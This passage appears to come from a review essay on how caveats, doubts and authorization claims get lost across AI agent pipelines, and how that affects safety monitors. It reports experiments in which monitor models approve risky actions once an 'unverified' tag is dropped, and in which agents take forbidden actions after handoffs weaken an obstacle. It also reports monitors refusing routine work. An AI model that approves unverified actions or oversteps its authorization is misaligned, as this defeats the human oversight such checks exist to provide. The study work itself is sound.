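An auditor can therefore use the scheme to find where a signal's meaning changed, but still needs the score's error rates at 0.60 to judge whether the router should rely on it. Xia and colleagues do not estimate how often signals drift. They found the least research on the points where signals reach people and institutions, which is also where the consequences tend to be most serious.

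### A model's opinion filed as an observation

A claim can also gain standing from the channel it arrives through. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, analyze agents that call on tools and build their next steps on the results. Their central notion is *warrant*, the support that connects a claim to the world. They write it as a pair:

warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩

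A claim rests on observations and on the inference rules that lead from them to the claim. A step strengthens the claim's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. *Semantic laundering* happens when a weakly warranted claim passes from one component to another and the system then treats it as strongly warranted, although no step has added either.

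In one example, an agent asks an "expert" tool, which is another language model, to diagnose a patient's symptoms. The tool suggests pneumonia with a confidence of 0.65. The program that runs the agent records this answer as an observation, just as it would a database result. From then on, the program lets the agent state the diagnosis without qualification.

Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to a puzzle that the philosopher Edmund Gettier published in 1963, about people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck. The chatbot's memory note "user is a nurse" fits the comparison. It is true and a regular procedure produced it, but that procedure would have produced the same note for an impostor.

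One account attributes the problem to agent frameworks that treat all tools alike, and proposes dividing tools into three classes. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports on the outside world. A *computation* tool transforms observations in a fixed way, such as by sorting them. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new claims. Under this proposal, a system may count the output of observers and computation tools as observations, but never the output of a generator.

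Some parts of a safety pipeline don't fit these classes well. A keyword filter is a computation tool, and it can show beyond dispute that a text contains the word "ricin", but it falls far short of showing that the user is dangerous. An activation probe performs fixed arithmetic, but its score is a guess based on training examples. A database query is classed as an observer, but if a summarizing model earlier wrote "user is a nurse" into memory, the query returns a generator's claim. Labeling each claim by its origin, instead of labeling each tool, would avoid these problems and fit Romanchuk and Bondar's own principle that warrant should depend on content and not on the channel.

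### The self-licensing theorem

Romanchuk and Bondar go on to argue that systems which ignore these classes cannot avoid circular justification. They call this the Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing, and it rests on three assumptions:

1. The agent's claims and the tools' outputs are of the same type, and the system treats them as interchangeable.
2. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever class of tool produced it.
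3. The system decides whether to assert a claim, assert it conditionally or refuse to, and claims generated by language models may influence that decision.

The proof begins with one model producing a claim, p₁. A tool passes p₁ to another model, which returns an assessment, p₂. The system accepts every tool result as an observation, so it accepts p₂ as one. It also allows generated claims to influence the status of other claims, so p₂ can help decide whether the system asserts p₁. But p₂ is itself only a generated claim, of the same type as p₁ and, according to Romanchuk and Bondar, from the same kind of process. The system has thus used one generated claim to justify another without any observation of the world. A more capable model in the tool wouldn't help, they argue, because it too would produce only claims.

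The assumptions already contain most of this conclusion. If a system treats model outputs as observations, and observations determine what it may assert, model outputs determine what it may assert. Romanchuk and Bondar concede that the assumptions are not logically necessary, but argue that they match the dominant design of agent frameworks. As evidence, they cite three frameworks and provide their own sample code, but they offer no survey of deployed systems.

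"Inevitable" is also too strong. The assumptions are only that generated claims *may* influence a status, and an agent whose tools were all sensors and databases could satisfy them without any model assessing another model's claim.

The proof also infers "same process" from "same type" too quickly. Two witnesses who watched an accident from different corners both give testimony, but the second isn't just repeating the first. In the proof, the model inside the tool receives only p₁. It may have general knowledge that bears on p₁, but it has no access to further information about the case, unlike a judge that receives the original exchange.

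A second radiologist who reads the same X-ray will catch errors as long as the two radiologists don't always make the same ones. Under Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, however, the second reading contributes nothing, because it adds neither an observation nor a validated rule. Second detectors are also useful when their errors are partly independent of the first's. In the example with a million exchanges, a flag from a second detector that copied the first in one case out of ten still multiplied the odds that an exchange was harmful by 8.3.

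The theorem is a proof about types of claims, so it can't settle how much two judges have in common, which is a matter of degree. A defender of the theorem could reply that language models resemble one another more than radiologists do, and this may well be true of many pairs of judges. The errors of the two jailbreak classifiers that Majhi and colleagues compared, for example, overlapped far more than independent errors would.

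Measurement also counts against the rule that a generator's output must always be treated as weak evidence. Xia and colleagues discuss methods that use cases with known answers to correct the results of a language model judge. Suppose such cases show that a judge flags 90 percent of harmful exchanges and 10 percent of harmless ones. If it then flags 18 percent of a new collection, about 10 percent of those exchanges are harmful, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18. The judge is still a generator, but its record on known cases shows how its flags relate to actual harm. The correction is valid only while new exchanges resemble the test cases.

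Only a narrower part of the argument holds up. A later model can add information about a case only if it receives more of the case than the earlier model's verdict. This already follows from the data processing inequality.

### Doubts that get lost at the handoff

A component's uncertainty can be lost even when the source of its claim is known. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that the parts of an agent mostly exchange commitments, such as search queries, tool calls and completed forms. The next component can execute these directly, but they contain no information about how close the decision was.

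Suppose an agent has to choose one of three search queries. In one situation it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. If π₁ and π₂ stand for these two states of mind and Φ for the rule that picks the most likely query, then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = q₁

The search tool receives the same query, q₁, in both situations, so any reliability estimate the next component calculates from q₁ alone must also be the same, even though the agent's confidence was near certainty in one and close to chance in the other. Shi and colleagues call this *confidence laundering*. The next component receives an uncertain decision in a well-formed, executable form and treats it as more reliable than it is.

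The argument applies fully only to a component that has just the query. A component that also has the user's question can weigh the three queries itself and may find them about equally good. Shi and colleagues accept that such re-estimation is useful and often necessary, but note that it can't fully recover the doubts that shaped the original choice.

Shi and colleagues consider a confidence score on every handoff useful for simple risks but insufficient in general, because a single number merges reasons for doubt that call for different responses. The nurse's 0.62 could mean that the classifier gave substantial weight to both "toxicology" and "clinical care", which a closer reading might resolve. It could also mean that an attached file failed to load, or that the conversation was in a language the classifier handles poorly, and rereading would help with neither.

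Researchers had similar concerns about the expert systems of the 1980s, which drew conclusions from hand-written rules. Cohen and Grinberg, in *A framework for heuristic reasoning about uncertainty*, proposed that a program keep *endorsements*, explicit records of the reasons for believing or disbelieving a hypothesis. They compared the process to a bureaucracy, where work moves to the next stage only after an official endorses it. People can read endorsements, but someone has to decide in advance which reasons are worth recording.

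Shi and colleagues look for the reasons inside the model instead. They propose passing on *latent uncertainty*, the part of the model's internal activations that reflects its uncertainty. The simplest version uses a probe to turn the activations into a risk score, which is again a single number. A richer version adds a few vectors to the next model's input, and the richest passes on some of the activations themselves. They acknowledge that this requires access to the model's internals and compatible components, and that people can't easily interpret the result. A human reviewer would still need a summary in words.

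Romanchuk and Bondar, by contrast, hold that a model's confidence is not enough reason to believe its output. The two positions conflict less when the signal indicates uncertainty. If that uncertainty has predictive value, it gives the next component a reason only to check the output, which needs much less support than blocking it.

### What the latent-uncertainty experiment measured

Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, on questions from HotpotQA, a collection in which answers often require combining several facts. For each question, the model wrote a web search query, read the results and gave an answer. The researchers sampled 20 such answers per question, grouped them by meaning and calculated how widely they were scattered:

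H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the 20 answers that fall into group i. H is zero if all the answers agree and grows as they spread over more groups. Questions with widely scattered answers were labeled "high uncertainty".

The researchers then compared how well a predictor could recover this label from different kinds of handoff. They reported accuracy and AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a random high-uncertainty question above a random low-uncertainty one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

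| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and signal from the model's activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The activations contained information that the answer lacked. The dataset's difficulty ratings would have been a poor substitute for them, since the model was highly uncertain on 78 percent of the easy questions, 82 percent of the medium ones and 77 percent of the hard ones.

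In that breakdown, 79 percent of the 600 questions had the high-uncertainty label. If the comparison of handoffs used the same labels, a predictor that always answered "high uncertainty" would have been right 79 percent of the time. It would have been more accurate than the predictors that received only the answer, or the answer and a score, about as accurate as the one that received a description, and clearly less accurate than the one that received the activations.

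The labels record how much the answers varied, not whether they were correct, so a model that gave the same wrong answer 20 times would be labeled certain. Shi and colleagues also report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they compared, but they don't explain how they measured the reduction. None of the tasks involved safety flags.

The experiment also leaves open whether a single number is enough. Calculating an AUROC requires ranking the questions by a single number each, so whatever the activations contributed to the 0.874 could have been passed on as one score, calculated by a probe before the answer was sent. The uncertainty score in the comparison was evidently worse, which is a reason to look for better scores. A direct test would ask the next component to choose a response, such as searching again or asking the user to clarify, and compare how often it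 chose well with a good score and with the activations.

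## Experiments on what language-model pipelines do to caveats

Shi and colleagues measured how much doubt is lost in a handoff, but not what the next component decides. Hu measured that decision in the July 2026 study of *monitors*, the AI models that approve or refuse other agents' actions. Hu kept the proposed action the same across tests and changed only the note about its authorization.

Hu wrote 56 typical office and IT requests. Forty are risky, meaning they are acceptable only with proper approval, such as paying a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. The other 16 are routine, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar, and a monitor should approve them regardless. They show whether a monitor can tell risky requests from routine ones or just refuses a lot. Hu left out plainly harmful actions because a capable monitor would refuse them whatever the note contained.

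Each request came with one of four notes:

1. No claim about authorization.
2. A claim with a caveat: "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
3. The bare claim: "this action is authorized".
4. A verified claim: "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

By Hu's standard, only the fourth note justifies approving a risky action. The table gives the approval rates for the 40 risky actions.

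| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Bare claim | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67% | 78% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 50% | 88% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 65% | 88% | 86% |
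| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

The first nine are fairly small models that Hu ran directly. For these, the rate is the average probability that the model gave to "approve" when it had to choose between approving and refusing, so a rate of 60 percent doesn't mean that Llama approved 24 of the 40 actions. The last two models run on their makers' servers, so Hu collected five written answers per request and counted the approvals.

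As with Qwen2.5-14B in the earlier example, removing the caveat raised approval on Llama-3.1-8B, from 5 to 60 percent, and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 6 to 99 percent. The first column, which shows approval when the note made no claim, helps explain these jumps. Qwen2.5-14B approved 75 percent of the risky actions in that case. The caveat lowered approval from that level by 66 points and the bare claim raised it by 22, so most of the jump came from losing a warning. On Llama, the caveat lowered approval by only 19 points and the bare claim raised it by 36, so most of the jump came from the claim itself.

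Only four of the eleven monitors approved less often with the marked claim than with no claim. The other seven approved more often, even though the note itself called the claim unverified. The most extreme was Qwen2.5-3B, whose approval rate rose from 4 percent with no claim to 99 percent with the marked claim. Preserving every caveat in the pipeline would not help a monitor like that. The largest jumps occurred in monitors that heeded the caveat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the eleven, had the largest, which makes the effect harder to dismiss as a weakness of old models.

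Hu also attached notes to requests that other researchers had written. On 754 harmful prompts from a collection called WildGuard, nine monitors approved an average of 16 percent with no note, 23 percent when the note contained a claim attributed to a supervisor and marked "unverified", 30 percent when that word was removed, and 37 percent when the claim was marked "verified". One of these prompts asks for help stealing employees' passwords, which no supervisor's approval would make acceptable. On 250 unsafe agent actions from ATBench, such as sending $5,000 to an unfamiliar account, the corresponding averages were 53, 63, 74 and 76 percent. These tests isolate the caveat less cleanly, because the note without "unverified" still attributed the claim to a supervisor.

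### Where the caveat disappears

The four-note test shows what happens once a caveat is gone, but Hu had removed the caveat by hand. To test whether ordinary pipeline components would remove caveats unprompted, Hu had five models summarize requests containing an unverified claim, and had five models compress such requests into short notes for an agent's memory. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether each result still presented the claim as unverified. They agreed on 93 percent of the results in each task, but no person checked their labels.

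The summarizers dropped the caveat in 10 to 13 percent of 60 summaries, depending on which of two judges is used. Nearly all of these summaries came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which dropped the caveat in 5 to 7 of its 12. Mistral-7B dropped it once, and the other three models never did. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often a decent summarizer would drop the caveat.

The models lost the caveat much more often in memory notes than in summaries, with loss rates ranging from 36 percent of notes for Mistral-7B to 90 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had kept the caveat in all 12 of its summaries, so the job a model is given seems to matter at least as much as the model itself. A memory note has to be short, and "not verified" is probably one of the first details a model cuts because the phrase doesn't describe the task.

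Hu's first attempts at labeling suggest that an operator's automatic checks for caveats lost at handoffs could be unreliable. GPT-4o-mini judged that 75 percent of the summaries had lost the caveat, about six times too many. Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite error and never used the label "lost", even for the 163 memory notes that Qwen2.5-14B had labeled that way.

### When the wording survives and approval stays high

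Hu then connected the parts into a pipeline. One model proposed an action with an unverified claim, Qwen2.5-1.5B summarized it, and Qwen2.5-7B compressed the summary for memory. A monitor then made its decision based on the compressed summary.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved: caveat intact | Risky actions approved: after the pipeline | Routine requests refused: caveat intact | Routine requests refused: after the pipeline |
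|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

The right half of the table shows that monitors given the intact caveat also refused many routine actions. Averaged over the three monitors, they refused 97 percent of risky actions and 68 percent of routine ones, a gap of 29 points. After the caveat had passed through the pipeline, the figures were 32 percent and zero, a gap of 32 points. By this measure, the monitors distinguished risky from routine requests about equally well in both conditions, but the intact caveat made them refuse more of both.

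The rates also depend heavily on details of the setup. With the caveat in place, Qwen2.5-7B approved 50 percent of the risky actions in the four-note test but only 4 percent in this one.

Hu tested whether the tiny summarizer explained the high approval rates by replacing it with Llama-3.1-8B and leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. The share of final notes that kept the wording about verification rose from 59 to 98 percent, but approval of risky actions fell only from 58 to 48 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 53 to 43 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. With 40 risky actions, the margins of error are wide enough that even this improvement is uncertain. Approval clearly stayed far above the 0 to 4 percent that Hu measured with the caveat in its original place.

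Hu's explanation is that the notes separated the caveat from the claim. A typical note ended "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The note includes all the information, but the authorization now reads as settled and the lack of verification as an administrative detail. An automatic check for the caveat's wording would have passed nearly every note.

This explanation fits the example, though Hu supports it with representative notes, not a count. Another of Hu's results complicates it. When Llama's summaries went straight to a monitor, with no memory step, approval rose by only 6 points. That test used different requests, but it suggests that the memory step caused much of the increase in approval in the pipeline that included it.

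### Repairs that rely on wording

Hu tested whether putting a caveat back would lower approval. For each monitor, Hu added "UNVERIFIED, requester-reported" to the end of the 15 notes from which the pipeline had removed the caveat. Approval fell from 85 to 69 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 73 to 55 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 68 to 41 percent on Qwen2.5-14B. With the original caveat in place, approval on the same items had been at most 8 percent.

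Placing the tag directly beside the claim lowered approval further on all three monitors. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, approval was 99 percent with the tag at the end and 57 percent with it beside the claim. But Hu could make this comparison on only 4 of the 15 notes, too few to settle how much placement matters.

In the other 11 notes, the claim of authorization had disappeared along with the caveat, yet the monitors approved many of those actions too. These approvals do not fit Hu's account, in which an unverified claim passes for a verified one, as in the semantic laundering that Romanchuk and Bondar describe. Compression had presumably turned a request awaiting approval into a plain instruction.

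Hu also tried telling the monitors to accept an authorization only if the note explicitly called it verified. This worked on Qwen2.5-14B, which still approved 99 percent of routine requests with verified authorization. Llama-3.1-8B approved only 2 percent of them. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the missing caveat made a bigger difference than it had without the instruction.

Instructing the summarizer to preserve the status of claims worked better, removing the effect on Llama and Mistral and reducing it on the Qwen models. Passing the status on as a structured data field was unreliable, since one summarizer usually kept the field and another usually dropped it.

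The wording of a caveat also affects how often monitors approve risky actions. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87 percent of them when the claim was labeled "requester-reported", which names the source without indicating that the claim is unchecked, and 16 percent when it was labeled "unverified". Llama approved 60 percent with the bare claim, 19 percent with "requester-reported" and 5 percent with "unverified", so for that model naming the source accounted for most of the drop. An explicit warning reduced approval to zero on all three monitors in this test. The test included only risky actions, so it did not measure how many routine requests the warning would have blocked.

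### Alarms that lose their force

A justified warning can also lose authority in a pipeline, the reverse of what happened in Hu's tests, where a clearance gained authority it had not earned. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, set up office tasks with a real obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. One model reviewed the task and correctly identified the obstacle, a second wrote the handoff, and a third chose what to do after seeing only that handoff. In one example, the second model mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality to complete later, and the third model asked to send the document.

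When the handoff passed on the obstacle unchanged, no model took a forbidden action. Repeated compression weakened or removed the obstacle in 97 percent of handoffs and led to forbidden actions in 32 percent of runs. When handoffs deferred the problem to someone else, fewer of them weakened or removed the obstacle (77 percent), but more runs led to forbidden actions (61 percent). The share of handoffs that weaken or remove the obstacle is therefore a poor predictor of harm.

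These rates don't describe ordinary office work, because the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken an obstacle. Their standard instructions also told the last model to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop. Once an obstacle had become a caveat, a model that went ahead was following its instructions.

The attempts to repair damaged handoffs are more informative. In one comparison, the last model took a forbidden action in 81 percent of runs with damaged handoffs. Adding back the fact that an approval was missing reduced this only to 73 percent, while adding a stop label reduced it to zero. The model responded far more to the label than to the finding behind it. This helps when the label is correct, but a model that follows a stop label without being given the reason will presumably follow a mistaken one just as readily.

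An instruction to check for authorization also worked for Sun and colleagues, cutting forbidden actions from 85 to 1.6 percent even though the handoffs were as damaged as before. This result does not necessarily contradict Hu's mixed ones, because the tests differed. Sun and colleagues' models could choose a safe alternative or ask for approval, whereas Hu's monitors could only approve or refuse. Every task Sun and colleagues used also contained a real obstacle, so a model that always asked for approval would have scored perfectly. Hu's test included routine requests, which exposed that kind of overcaution.

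### Summaries that drop hedges and judges that punish them

Caveats also disappear from summaries unrelated to authorization. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for conclusions that were broader than those in the original, for instance because the summary left out a detail that limited a study's scope. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when asked to be accurate.

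The odds that a summary contained a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for models as for people. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones, so one can't assume that better models will solve the problem on their own. However, the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined how transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos change when a model shortens them before another step checks them for medical misinformation. Summaries tended to lose the speakers' conversational hedges. Formal expressions of uncertainty became slightly more common, but not enough to offset the loss, and the pattern varied with how the researchers prepared the input. A tool that looked only for formal hedges would have missed the loss or even counted the change as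 an improvement.

A summarizer that keeps a hedge may get a lower grade if another model judges its output. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested how hedges affect model judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). They added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers to factual questions without changing the content. Five language models then judged whether the answers were correct, using a reference answer.

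As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 93 percent of GPT-4's correct answers when they were stated plainly and 74 percent when they were hedged. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95 to 48 percent, while the rates for GPT-4-turbo and the human judges hardly changed. Llama-3-8B also rejected more *incorrect* answers when they were hedged, 87 percent instead of 47, because hedging made it more likely to reject an answer whether or not it was correct. Hu's monitors reacted to the word "unverified" in much the same way.

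In another test, a Llama model compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 59 percent of the time, but only 23 percent after Lee and colleagues added hedges to those answers. A pipeline that uses a judge like this to choose among draft summaries will tend to pick the draft without the caveat, so the caveat can be lost even if no component deletes it.

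### Expert titles that nobody checked

In Hu's notes, the claim came from a planning agent or an unnamed supervisor. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied the rank of the person making a claim. Eleven models received multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line stating which answer a person of a given rank thought was right. In medicine, that person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The line gave no reasons, so only the person's rank could make a difference.

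One of the models, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters, answered 54 percent of one set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a physician did. The model also became more confident when the endorsement came from a physician. Models built to reason at length were about as susceptible as the others.

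Deferring to a physician can be reasonable. The same model's accuracy rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the right answer, so following the physician would improve its accuracy overall if physicians were right more than about 48 percent of the time. Accuracy fell by 13 points when a first-year student endorsed the right answer, so the student's rank also counted against correct information.

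The model had only the word "physician" to go on and could not check the title, just as a later stage could not check the memory note "user is a nurse". Mammen and colleagues weakened the deference by subtracting a pattern associated with expert-sounding language from the model's activations. This brought accuracy back toward its unaided level when the physician was wrong. Using this method on every endorsement would presumably also lose some of the benefit when the physician was right. The researchers tested only models with up to 32 billion parameters, and none of the questions involved safety decisions.

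### False figures that become conclusions

A claim can also become harder to doubt because later stages build on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed false numbers through a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third turned them into prose, and the fourth reviewed the text without access to the filings. In their example, a company's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The second agent calculates an increase from the wrong number, the third writes about cost pressures, and the reviewer praises the analysis.

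The researchers planted 346 such errors just after the first stage. GPT-4o searched for suspicious claims without access to the sources and found 72 percent of the errors at that point and 51 percent in the final reports. An automatic comparison with reference data found 92 percent and 67 percent. In the final reports, 24 percent of the errors escaped both checks.

Singh and Pawar then compared where in the pipeline to check for errors. With no checks, 61 percent of the errors survived. Checking against reference data only at the end left 58 percent, and checking after every handoff left 16 percent. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the final check could only detect errors, while the earlier checks also sent corrections to the next agent. A fairer comparison would have let the final check send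 back a faulty report.

Their results also show that different checks can miss the same errors. The three checks caught 75, 52 and 11 percent of the errors. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 89 percent. They actually caught 77 percent, barely more than the first check alone.

False claims can also persist after their source is gone. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), several agents each held part of the evidence and had to work out the facts by talking to one another. They did well when all were honest. But if one agent with key evidence gave false information, honest agents could keep repeating it after that agent had left. Agents with no evidence of their own weakened the group's agreement on the false answer but didn't lead it to the true one.

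### From test pipelines to deployed ones

In a laboratory pipeline, researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone. Hu's four notes offer a cleaner comparison than any deployed system does, and the result is hard to explain away. For some monitors, a missing caveat is enough to turn refusal into approval. Tests of this kind can't show how often this happens in real systems.

Most of Hu's models were small, and several dated from 2024. One person wrote all the requests for the main test. The monitors had to approve or refuse immediately and could not ask a question, look up the authorization or pass the case to a person. A stronger monitor with those options might well notice that a note lacks any evidence of approval, or it might rely too much on a fluent summary. Experiments on small models can't show which would happen.

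Hu's mix of requests was also artificial, because 40 of the 56 were risky, whereas most of what real agents do is routine. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 requests, 100 of them risky, and its monitors approve and refuse requests at the average rates of Hu's three. With every caveat intact, the monitors would approve 3 risky actions and refuse about 6,700 routine ones. With the lossy pipeline, they would approve 68 risky actions and refuse no routine ones. Employees would quickly complain about the first system. The second would seem to work well until one of the 68 actions caused visible damage, so a company that judged its pipeline by complaints would have good reason to keep the version that loses caveats.

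## Measurements from deployed AI guardrails

In Hu's tests, the experimenter decided how many requests would be risky, whereas nearly all users of a public chatbot want something harmless. Anthropic has published figures from two guardrails that handle this kind of traffic. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a weak signal to select exchanges for a closer look. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its guardrail used very broad signals to select which model would answer.

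### A probe that can only escalate

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that stops Claude models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, a probe scores its activations. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads and scores the exchange. The two scores together determine whether the system blocks the answer.

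From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the researchers ran the system as a *shadow deployment*, judging real exchanges without acting on its verdicts. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05 percent, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges.

The probe only escalates exchanges, so its designers can set the threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack. If the probe refused exchanges on its own at that threshold, users would see 110 times as many refusals. To avoid that, the designers would have to raise the threshold and miss more attacks, or run a much better detector on every exchange.

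The better detector would require a lot of computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per *token* (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

The probe scores the answer token by token, so a long answer gives it thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. To reduce false alarms, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, and the deployed version keeps a running average. This makes one high score on the name of a poison count much less than a passage that scores high throughout.

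### Why the probe's score stays with the case

For an escalated exchange, the system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

A *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for a probability of 50 percent, about 2.2 for 90 percent, and negative below 50 percent.

Suppose the probe escalates two exchanges with logits of 1 and 5, and the classifier gives both a logit of −1, leaning toward harmless. Their final scores are 0.10 and 2.30. If the probe had passed on only a flag, the system would have had to treat them alike. The escalation itself adds nothing to the final score, so the formula counts the probe's evidence only once, and a strongly negative classifier logit can outweigh it.

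However, the final score is not a probability of harm. If two independent detectors both give a logit of 2, their agreement should raise the odds above what either indicates alone, but a weighted average of the two is still 2. This doesn't affect blocking, because engineers can set the threshold to suit the scale, but it would mislead a reviewer who converted the score into a percentage.

Combining the scores is useful only if the two detectors make somewhat different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons information. They compared how the detectors' scores ranked the exchanges using the *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than the correlation between two separate classifier models. The probe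 and the Haiku-based classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers tuned the weights for combining the scores on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

All 7,000 exchanges were attempted attacks, so the correlation is evidence of how much the two detectors agree about which attacks are most suspicious. It doesn't show whether they wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges, and that overlap largely determines how much a second flag adds when harm is rare. Harmless science may be a weak spot for the probe, which flagged more of it than the other classifiers did after the researchers set them all to the same refusal rate on ordinary chat.

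The traffic figures show that the second stage did not simply copy the probe's flag. If it had, it would have refused all 55,000 escalated exchanges, but it cleared about 109 of every 110.

### Two refusal rates for the same older system

The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent that Anthropic reported in 2025 for the first Constitutional Classifiers, a drop of 87 percent. But its comparison of four systems lists a rate of 0.073 percent for the older design, which would make the drop 32 percent.

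| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The 0.073 percent figure comes from a later implementation of the older design, and different traffic may account for part of the gap. Cunningham and colleagues don't reconcile the two numbers. In their comparison, the final system refuses slightly more requests than the two intermediate versions, and its clearest advantage is that it costs less to run.

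Its lead in security is less certain. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that worked on more than five of eight target questions. They had found two in 226,000 attempts on the single classifier. These counts are too small to show which system is harder to break.

In the paper, 0.05 percent is the share of all queries refused, but when Anthropic announced the system, it presented this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The number barely changes, because wrongful refusals can't outnumber all refusals and nearly all queries are harmless. But the new wording hides the question of how many refusals were correct. A rate of 0.05 percent means 500 refusals per million queries. If 100 of those million queries were harmful, at most 20 percent of the refusals could have been correct, and if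 10 were harmful, at most 2 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues also found during testing that ordinary software bugs can let attacks through. A classifier that fails to run flags nothing, and a pipeline that treats the absence of a flag as approval will pass the exchange.

### OpenAI's filter for topics

Anthropic's probe looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. OpenAI's first check is broader. Its 2025 system card for GPT-5, which Cunningham and colleagues quote, describes the first tier as a fast classifier that determines "whether or not the content is related to biology." A second check, which uses more compute, runs only if the classifier finds a sensitive topic.

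A filter like this can identify the topic very accurately and still be a poor guide to danger. Suppose it fires on every biology question, and biology makes up 2 percent of harmless traffic. Its likelihood ratio for biological misuse is 50 across all traffic but only 1 among biology questions, because it fires on both a nurse and a would-be poisoner. The flag is a good reason to run the second check, but it doesn't help with that check's main task, which is to tell the two apart.

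The topic flag would have unearned authority if it could trigger one of OpenAI's more severe consequences, such as loss of access to a model, without a further check.

### Fable 5's broad classifiers

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers. At launch, these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's answers to train another). Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The biology classifier at first flagged almost every biology question, so a signal about as broad as OpenAI's topic filter changed which model answered.

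The difference comes from scope, because Anthropic defined what the cybersecurity safeguard should catch much more broadly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, this safeguard also uses a probe that escalates to a classifier, and both contribute to the decision.

Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that more than 95 percent of sessions had no fallback. This figure is hard to compare with the 0.05 percent from Constitutional Classifiers++ because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and fallbacks occurred at random, a fallback in 5 percent of sessions would mean about one in every 390 requests. In reality, fallbacks cluster, and a toxicologist would have seen far more of them than a novelist.

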